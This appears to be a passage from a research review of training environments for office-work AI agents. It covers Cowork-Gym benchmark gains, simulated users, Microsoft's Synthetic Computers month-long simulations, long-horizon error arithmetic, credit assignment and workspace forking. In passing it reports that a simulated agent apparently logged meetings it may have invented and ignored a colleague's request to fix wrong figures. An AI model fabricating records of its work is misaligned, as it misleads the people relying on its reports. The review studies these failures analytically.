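Zou and colleagues trained three Qwen models with SFT and then GRPO. Two of the six benchmarks are especially relevant to shared workspaces. *ClawMark* (2026) has 100 office tasks, each lasting two to six simulated working days. Emails arrive and records change between days, and nearly half of the changes come without notice. *WildClawBench* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in real software and grades them with code checks and a model. The others cover work with large file collections (Workspace-Bench), professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) and general assistant work (PawBench and ClawEval).

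| Benchmark | 9B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace-Bench | 23.7 → 38.4 | 52.3 → 54.1 | 50.8 → 52.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 2.1 → 15.4 | 23.1 → 29.0 | 17.9 → 25.8 |
| WildClawBench | 23.0 → 24.4 | 37.3 → 42.4 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| PawBench | 70.7 → 77.0 | 80.6 → 84.0 | 77.4 → 81.9 |
| ClawEval | 65.4 → 72.6 | 73.1 → 85.1 | 72.5 → 77.3 |
| ClawMark | 32.8 → 41.9 | 62.3 → 72.5 | 53.4 → 60.1 |
| Average gain | 8.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

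Seventeen of the 18 scores rose. The exception was the 35B model's score on WildClawBench, which fell by half a point. According to *SkillClaw* (2026), that benchmark has 60 tasks, so the drop equals about a third of one task and could easily be chance. The 9B model's gain there also equals less than one task.

The 27B model's average of 61.2 almost equals the 61.6 of the far larger GLM-5.2. The 27B model's first place on PawBench is less certain, because the models may have been tested on different versions of the benchmark. The pass rates of the three trained models and their originals are all consistent with 330 attempts, such as 110 tasks tried three times, while those of the seven other models are all consistent with 372. This doesn't affect the trained models' gains over their originals.

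ClawMark's scores also need careful reading because they give partial credit. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 75.8, but no model passed every check on more than 20% of the tasks. Zou and colleagues report only the partial-credit score, so an agent that scored 72.5 may still have fully completed few tasks.

### What the multi-turn trajectories added

About a third of the recorded trajectories contain more than one message from the user. To test their value, Zou and colleagues trained the 27B model with and without them:

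| Training data | ClawEval | ClawEval, multi-turn tasks | Pass rate on those tasks | ClawMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1 | 80.6 | 71.1% | 62.3 |
| Single-turn only | 84.1 | 84.0 | 83.3% | 69.3 |
| Single-turn and multi-turn | 85.1 | 84.4 | 81.6% | 72.5 |

Single-turn trajectories alone produced over 90% of the gain on ClawEval and about two-thirds of the gain on ClawMark. Adding multi-turn trajectories helped most on ClawMark, where the workspace changes between days. But adding them also increased the total amount of data, which may have helped too.

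The pass rate on ClawEval's multi-turn tasks fell slightly. The percentages are consistent with 38 tasks attempted three times each, which would mean two fewer passes out of 114 attempts.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the user's file edits, the system's most distinctive feature, because a trajectory counts as multi-turn whether the user edited a file or only sent another message. Zou and colleagues don't report how many trajectories contain a user's edit. To find out whether the edits help, they could train one model with a user who edits files and another with a user who only describes the same changes in messages.

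### A new harness and loss of general ability

The trajectories came from two harnesses, QwenPaw and OpenClaw. In another experiment, the 9B model also took PawBench in Hermes, a harness that had supplied no training data:

| Training data | QwenPaw | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| QwenPaw only | 29.1% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| OpenClaw only | 30.0% | 29.1% | 24.5% |
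| Both | 31.8% | 31.8% | 24.5% |

On Hermes, the pass rate rose by 9 points, or about 10 tasks out of 110. This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn the format of one harness, which was a serious concern with Agent World Model. Using two harnesses gave no better result on Hermes than using OpenClaw alone.

SFT on office tasks also made a model worse at answering graduate-level science questions. It scored 4.5 points lower on the GPQA-Diamond test than a model that learned the same skills through on-policy distillation. In this method, a fresh copy of the original model attempts the tasks itself instead of imitating recordings. At each token, the copy learns to match the already trained model's probabilities for the next token.

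The distilled copy stayed close to the original model on GPQA-Diamond. On a version of ClawEval that requires success in all three attempts, it gained 4.5 points, about 80% of its teacher's gain. This makes distillation a good option if general knowledge matters. However, the results on the six benchmarks come from models trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, not from distilled copies, and a single science test can't show how much other general ability was lost in training.

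### Mostly short work

The median valid trajectory has 10 steps in which the agent used a tool. Only 13.9% of valid trajectories have more than 20, and 1.23% (303) have more than 40. By comparison, models averaged 56 to 61 tool calls on AutomationBench Pro.

The validity checks removed long trajectories more often than short ones. Before filtering, 15.8% of single-turn trajectories and 32.7% of multi-turn ones had more than 20 steps, about 16,600 in total. Of these, 3,437 (21%) passed the checks, compared with 35% of the shorter ones. This is hard to avoid when a system keeps only successful work, but it means the SFT data contain relatively few examples of the work agents find hardest.

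*CoworkEnv*, a smaller system from the same month, also favours short tasks. Its conversion program discards any trajectory with more than 20 tool calls, and the 937 trajectories that remained in one batch averaged 6.8 calls. In both systems, the agent mostly practises tasks that take minutes, whereas other researchers have simulated a month of work.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

Zou and colleagues report benchmark scores for the original models and after both SFT and reinforcement learning. They don't report scores after SFT alone for all six benchmarks, so most of the gain could have come from imitation, as it did with ToolSpace.

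A chart of the SFT stage gives only a rough indication of how much reinforcement learning contributed. The 9B model's ClawEval score rose 4.7 points from the start of the chart to the end, and the finished model scores 7.2 points higher than the original. If the chart starts with the original model, reinforcement learning would account for the remaining 2.5 points, but the chart may start with a model that had already had some training.

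*CoworkEnv* has the same gap. Its 8B model went from 46.6 to 64.1 on ClawEval's general and multi-turn tasks after SFT alone. Four other versions had a round of SFT followed by different kinds of reinforcement learning, and scored between 54.3 and 60.7. These versions have no reported score from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether, or how much, it helped. In both systems, one extra test of the model saved before reinforcement learning would answer the question.

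If imitation produced nearly all the gain, a developer could collect the trajectories once and wouldn't need to run a workspace with a responsive user during training.

### Simulated users and real ones

Zou and colleagues cite research showing that simulated users are too cooperative, but they didn't compare their own simulator with people. One of the studies they cite, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

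The models made the agent's job easier by giving more details at the start and complaining less when something went wrong. They were also more polite and wordier. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Cowork-Gym's simulator should avoid some of this, because its instructions limit what the user knows and delay some information until it becomes relevant. But instructions may not be enough, because when Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic personality for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, yet its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

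*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other participants.

An easy simulated user may still be useful for training an assistant, so the most relevant evidence comes from training experiments. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. When a model simply played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real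 users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

In an automated test, adding personalities to the role-playing model improved the assistant it trained, but less than learning from real messages did. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no clear difference for mathematics or coding. An unrealistic user may therefore do less harm in a Cowork-Gym task with one correct total than in one that asks for a persuasive report.

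*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's own explanations of why they wrote each message. The simulator also learned 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements little by little or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine simulated users that were new to both groups. These tests didn't include real people, so they are weaker evidence than the results from Suh and colleagues.

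All of these studies concern conversation, and none compared how people and simulators edit shared files, for example how often they change something without mentioning it or accidentally overwrite the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tests with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set. In Cowork-Gym, a person could take the simulated user's place, with the same private profile and shared folder, and the researchers could record what that person edits and when.

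## Synthetic Computers: a month of simulated office work

Most of Cowork-Gym's tasks are short. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, April 2026) describes a system whose runs average more than 2,000 turns. Language models invent office workers, fill a computer with documents for each one, and then do a month of that person's job.

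### The financial adviser's computer

Each computer starts from a persona, a few sentences about a possible user. One persona is a financial adviser who uses forecasts from the investment company Vanguard to balance shares and bonds. A model expands this persona into a profile of Margaret Forsythe, a senior adviser in Denver with more than 16 years of experience. The profile lists Forsythe's projects, colleagues and habits, such as keeping the source PDFs for each spreadsheet and adding version numbers to file names.

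A model then plans every file before writing any of them. The plan gives each file a location, a date, a type and a description. It also contains a dependency graph, which records when one file cites another, takes data from it or replaces it as a newer version. Part of Forsythe's graph looks like this:

1. On 10 January 2025, Forsythe downloads a PDF of Vanguard's return forecasts.
2. Five days later, Forsythe copies the forecasts into a workbook.
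3. In September, Forsythe uses the workbook and a file of interest-rate data to compare seven mixes of shares and bonds.

The system creates the files in dependency order, so everything a document draws on exists before an agent writes it. The agent that writes the September comparison, for example, can open the workbook and use its forecasts. If it had only a description of the workbook, it would have to invent plausible forecasts, and the computer would hold two conflicting sets. The system downloads public documents where it can.

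### Why links matter more than the number of files

Because the files are linked, a change to one affects others. When Vanguard publishes new forecasts, the workbook, the portfolio models, the report and the slides all have to change. An agent can also follow the links backwards to find where a suspicious number came from. A thousand unrelated files would make the right one harder to find, but the agent could ignore the rest after finding it.

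Forsythe's simulated month shows how hard it is to keep documents consistent. The finished documents gave four different figures (14%, 19%, 20% and 27.4%) for large US companies' share of the most cautious portfolio. One memo instructed advisers to tell clients that their emerging-market holdings would rise, although the investment committee had voted to cut them. The run lost 241 of 846 points, roughly 80 to 100 of them because documents disagreed, according to the review. An agent that writes one isolated file per task can't make this kind of mistake, so it can't learn to avoid it.

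Ge and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with unlinked files, so nobody has measured how much the links help. They also acknowledge that their synthetic computers are too tidy, with few of the duplicate drafts, abandoned files and stray screenshots found on real ones.

### Colleagues and daily sessions

A setup agent reads the profile and files, then sets the user's goals for the month. Forsythe gets five projects over 20 working days, including an update of the firm's model portfolios and an investment plan for a new client with $7.2 million.

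The setup agent also invents colleagues and clients and gives them private files that the working agent can't open until their owner shares them. Some files contain traps, such as the new client's account summary, which lists 18% in international shares although the individual holdings add up to 16.3%. A junior colleague deliberately confuses percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

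A second agent then does Forsythe's job. It plans each week, then works through the plan one day at a time. Each day is a new session, so the agent relies on what it wrote down to know about earlier days. Every morning it reads its activity log, checks the files and opens any replies from colleagues.

On the first Wednesday, the agent logged a 45-minute committee meeting and an hour-long client call, with detailed notes on both. The simulated colleagues otherwise take part by answering messages and sharing files, so the agent may have made up both conversations.

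| Average over 1,000 computers | |
|---|---|
| Files before the simulated month | 112 |
| Files after it | 197 |
| Turns | 2,272 |
| Running time | 8.6 hours |
| Simulated colleagues | 5.5 |
| Communications with them | 31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 set up the simulations. The thousand runs took about 8,600 hours in total, almost a year of continuous work for one agent.

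### How the runs improved the agent

Ge and colleagues did not update any model weights. They improved the agent by giving it written advice based on earlier runs:

1. A model reviewed each of 900 runs and reported what had gone well and badly.
2. A model extracted lessons from the reports, grouped them by occupation, merged similar ones and counted how often each came up.
3. A model turned the most common lessons into one set of instructions per occupation, called a skill.
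4. The agent received these skills while working on the 100 remaining computers.

The skill for financial analysts, for instance, includes an instruction for the agent to keep one authoritative source for every shared figure and to reopen that source before quoting the figure.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a scoring rubric for each of the 100 test computers, based on five separate runs of the same month. With the skills, the agent's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.6%, and it did better on 83 computers and worse on 17. Skills from 10 training computers gave no improvement, probably because they covered too few occupations. With skills from 100 computers, the agent did better than the original agent on 64% of the test computers, and with skills from 500, it did better on 75%.

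The second evaluation used GDPval, a public set of 220 professional tasks. A judge compared the two agents' work on each task using the official rubric. The agent with skills won 105 comparisons, lost 67 and tied 48. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The same skills also helped a weaker and a stronger Claude model, but by less. GDPval's tasks took an average of 31 turns and 17 minutes, so these results are good evidence that lessons from long simulations help with short tasks that other people wrote.

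But the experiment lacks an important comparison with skills that Claude could have written for each occupation from general knowledge, without any simulations. Any experienced office worker might give advice like "Make sure that your documents agree." Some of the benefit of using more training computers may also come from covering more occupations, which wouldn't require simulating a month of work.

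Ge and colleagues suggest training the lessons into the model's weights, discarding the skills and starting another round of simulations, but they have not tested this. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did update a model's weights on office tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model first imitated Claude Opus 4.5, then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, earning partial credit from a detailed rubric. Its GDPval score rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after imitation and to 51.0% after reinforcement learning. However, the recordings it imitated averaged 18 steps, less than a hundredth of the length of a Synthetic Computers run.

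### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose each step of a task has probability p of being correct, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing N steps is then pᴺ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 14% |
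| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about an 82% chance of finishing a 10-step task without an error, but only about a 2% chance of finishing a 200-step one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of tasks a model can finish. If an agent improves from 99% to 99.9% per step, the task length it can complete half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 690.

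Real agents follow this pattern only roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on tasks of increasing length, using 10,664 trajectories. A constant proportional decline in success fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success tended to stay high up to some length and then collapse.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the risk appear to fall.

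If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 5%, the average risk starts at 3%. After 50 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.5%, although the agent has not become more reliable on any task. Telling the two explanations apart requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

### What one comparison costs

One GRPO comparison of 16 eight-hour rollouts takes 128 agent-hours. If each rollout has a 1.8% chance of success and is scored pass or fail, all 16 would fail in about three-quarters of these comparisons, and the model would learn nothing from them.

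Agent World Model used 64 tasks per training step. If each task were a simulated month, one step would take more than 8,000 agent-hours. The rollouts can run in parallel, but an ordinary training step can't finish until the slowest rollout does. The longest of the 1,000 simulated months took 11.7 hours. If every step took that long, Agent World Model's 96 training steps would take about 47 days, even with more than a thousand workspaces running at once.

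A single final score gives almost no information about which of the 2,000 turns mattered. On day 17 of Forsythe's month, a colleague named Sandra Okonkwo pointed out three wrong numbers in a workbook and said not to submit it until they were fixed. Two days later, the agent sent Okonkwo a blank message, and it never corrected the numbers. The run scored 71.5%, and GRPO would apply the same advantage to the blank message as to the agent's careful work in the first week.

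### Recovering from errors

The pᴺ calculation assumes that no error can be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as a baseline and adds recovery in a simple model. In this model, an agent with no uncorrected error has a 3% chance of making one at each step. Until the error is corrected, it has a 5% chance at each step of becoming a permanent failure.

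An agent that never repairs an error has about an 11% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, that rises to about 64%. Under the same assumptions, the chance of lasting 2,000 steps is only about 0.01%. To complete a month of work, an agent must therefore not only repair errors but also make fewer of them, or work in an environment where most errors do little permanent damage.

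Office work often has that second property. The log of Forsythe's month contains 213 errors among 5,114 entries, yet the agent earned 71.5% of the points. Many of the errors were wrong folder names and badly formed commands, which the software reported immediately, so the agent could try again. The errors that lost the most points produced no error message, because a spreadsheet accepts outdated numbers as well as correct ones.

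*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B recovers from errors by itself. The model made at least one error in 96% of its trajectories on τ²-bench and 79% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but it later corrected only about 19% of the faulty steps. Recordings of flawless work contain no examples of recovery, so *ReflectPO* adds them to the training data.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs and no human checked its accuracy, so these percentages are approximate. They still suggest that environments should give agents practice at noticing contradictions, as Forsythe's conflicting account statements do, a conflict the agent caught.

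### Partial credit and intermediate checks

A score with many parts makes long rollouts more informative. *T1* (2026), a system for training command-line agents, began with pass-or-fail rewards, and on many hard tasks nearly every attempt got zero. *T1* then switched to a reward based on the number of individual checks passed, which let the model learn from tasks it couldn't yet finish.

Synthetic Computers already has rubrics suited to partial credit. The one for Forsythe's portfolio-rebalancing tool contains 55 items worth 176 points. Suppose four rollouts earn 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of the points. Pass-or-fail scoring would fail all four and give each an advantage of 0. With partial credit, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

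These advantages depend on the judge being accurate to within a few points. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so small differences can have as much influence as large ones. If the judge's scores vary by five points from one reading to the next, much of the update may come from chance.

Partial credit can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) notes that an attempt that reaches many intermediate points but never finishes can outscore one that succeeds by another route. To prevent this, its method gives full credit for earlier points that an attempt has made unnecessary by reaching a later one.

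Checks during the rollout help show when an agent made progress. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and uses changes in the results to credit individual turns. Such checks can also reveal when an agent stalls or undoes its own work, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes.

Checking after every turn would penalise necessary steps when documents are linked. After Forsythe updates the workbook, for example, the memo is inconsistent with it until Forsythe updates the memo too. Grading 2,000 intermediate states with a language model would also be expensive. The end of each of the 20 simulated workdays is a more natural place to check.

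### Credit for individual steps

When a task has a known answer, training can estimate the value of each tool call without a rubric. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for search agents in another system called TRACE, unrelated to the one that trains missing abilities separately. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model measures how likely the correct answer has become, given everything the agent has found so far. If d is the remaining gap, based on the negative log-probability of the answer, the credit for a call is

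δ = log(d before / d after)

A call that cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that cuts it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02, although the gap shrinks by the same amount. The credits for all the calls add up to log(first gap / last gap), so an agent can't raise the total by adding useless searches. The system also passes some credit back to earlier calls, because a search may become valuable only when the agent opens one of its results.

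Combined with GRPO's usual advantage, this raised Qwen3-4B's score on a difficult search benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include any improvement GRPO alone would have produced.

The method doesn't transfer easily to Forsythe's month, because there is no single correct portfolio report whose probability a model could measure. The month's length is another obstacle. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers had tested methods for assigning credit only on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns. With far more turns, estimating each turn's credit takes a lot of computation, and the estimates become unreliable.

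A training system could also compare shorter stretches of work. A simulated day takes about 24 minutes to run. If the system saved the computer on the morning of day 17 and ran 16 copies through that day, the comparison would take 6.4 agent-hours instead of 128. All 16 copies would share the same first 16 days, so the comparison would also focus on how the agent handles Okonkwo's corrections. But it would miss a shortcut that causes trouble only on day 20, so training would still need some complete runs.

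Ge and colleagues did not try this, but their daily sessions would make it fairly easy. Each session starts from the files, the log and the messages, so a copy of those should be enough. Copying a workspace in the middle of a day is harder.

### Copying a workspace while it is running

Suppose the agent has a half-completed refund form open in a browser, an unsaved change in a spreadsheet and a local server running. Much of this exists only in memory, so copying the files would not capture it. Restarting the programs and repeating every action takes time and may lead to a different state if a page loads more slowly or a remote service returns a different response.

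Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *BunshinRL*, built a way to copy, or fork, the whole running workspace. The system works on containers and takes these steps:

1. It briefly freezes the workspace and records its programs, their relationships, their open files and the exact point each has reached.
2. It rebuilds the same set of programs in a new container. Linux's ordinary fork command would make each new program a child of its original, which would break the relationships among them.
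3. It lets both workspaces read the same memory. When one of them changes a small block, it gets a private copy of that block, while everything else stays shared. This is called copy-on-write.
4. It shares the unchanged files in a similar way and gives the new workspace its own place to store changes.
5. It restores connections between programs inside the workspace, such as a browser and a local server, along with the windows, cursor and clipboard.

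The sharing matters because memory limits how many rollouts can run at once. If each workspace needs 4 gigabytes, 256 of them need about a terabyte without sharing. Rollouts of the same task start with identical programs and data, so most of their memory can stay shared at first.

BunshinRL also uses forks to save time. If a new rollout starts with the same tool calls as an earlier one, the system can restore the workspace those calls produced. While the agent is deciding what to do next, a small model can also predict the next call and run it in a fork. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the fork.

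Huang and colleagues tested BunshinRL with an 8-billion-parameter model, against CRIU, a standard tool for saving containers, and AgentENV, which uses small virtual machines:

| Measurement | BunshinRL | CRIU | AgentENV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One desktop and 16 forks, total memory | 10.0 GB | 17.8 GB | 12.3 GB |
| BunshinRL's saving in peak memory, OSWorld | – | 30% | 26% |
| BunshinRL's saving in peak memory, WebArena | – | 36%, with CRIU running smaller batches | 43% |

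Reusing and predicting tool calls cut the time for one pass through the OSWorld tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes. That is 18% less time; the paper's headline figure of 23% seems to refer to the increase in speed. Peak memory rose by only about 1 gigabyte, and average rewards stayed the same over five passes.

The savings would probably be smaller for a month of simulated work than for those rollouts, which took minutes, because workspaces share less memory as each one changes more of it. Reusing results also removes some natural variation. If a page timed out in the first rollout, a stored copy would repeat the timeout in every later one, and GRPO's comparison of the rollouts could be misleading.

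Restoring a saved workspace also can't fix a plan that was already wrong when the workspace was saved. In Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. In most of the others, the agent would have started again with the same faulty plan, instructions or rule for when to stop.

### Effects outside the workspace

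A fork copies only what is inside the container, so restoring an earlier copy can't undo a real refund or unsend an email to a real client. If an agent refunds a customer $80 and the system then restores the workspace from a minute earlier, the order page may show no refund even though the customer still has the money. The agent may then issue the refund again.

If a fork copied a live connection to an outside service, two workspaces would send messages through what the service treats as one connection. BunshinRL therefore closes outside connections when it forks a workspace, and each copy has to reconnect. It can also block network access while it tries out predicted calls, so that a wrong guess doesn't place an order.

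Some services let the sender attach a unique key to each request so that they can recognise and ignore repeats. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, such keys reduced duplicate actions from 28% to 4%. But after a rollback, an agent writes its request again and may change the amount or the wording, so a key based on the original request may not match.

For training, it is safer to simulate the outside services and save their state with the workspace. The same applies to simulated colleagues. If their message histories aren't forked along with the workspace, Okonkwo could reply in one copy of the month to an email that the agent sent only in another.
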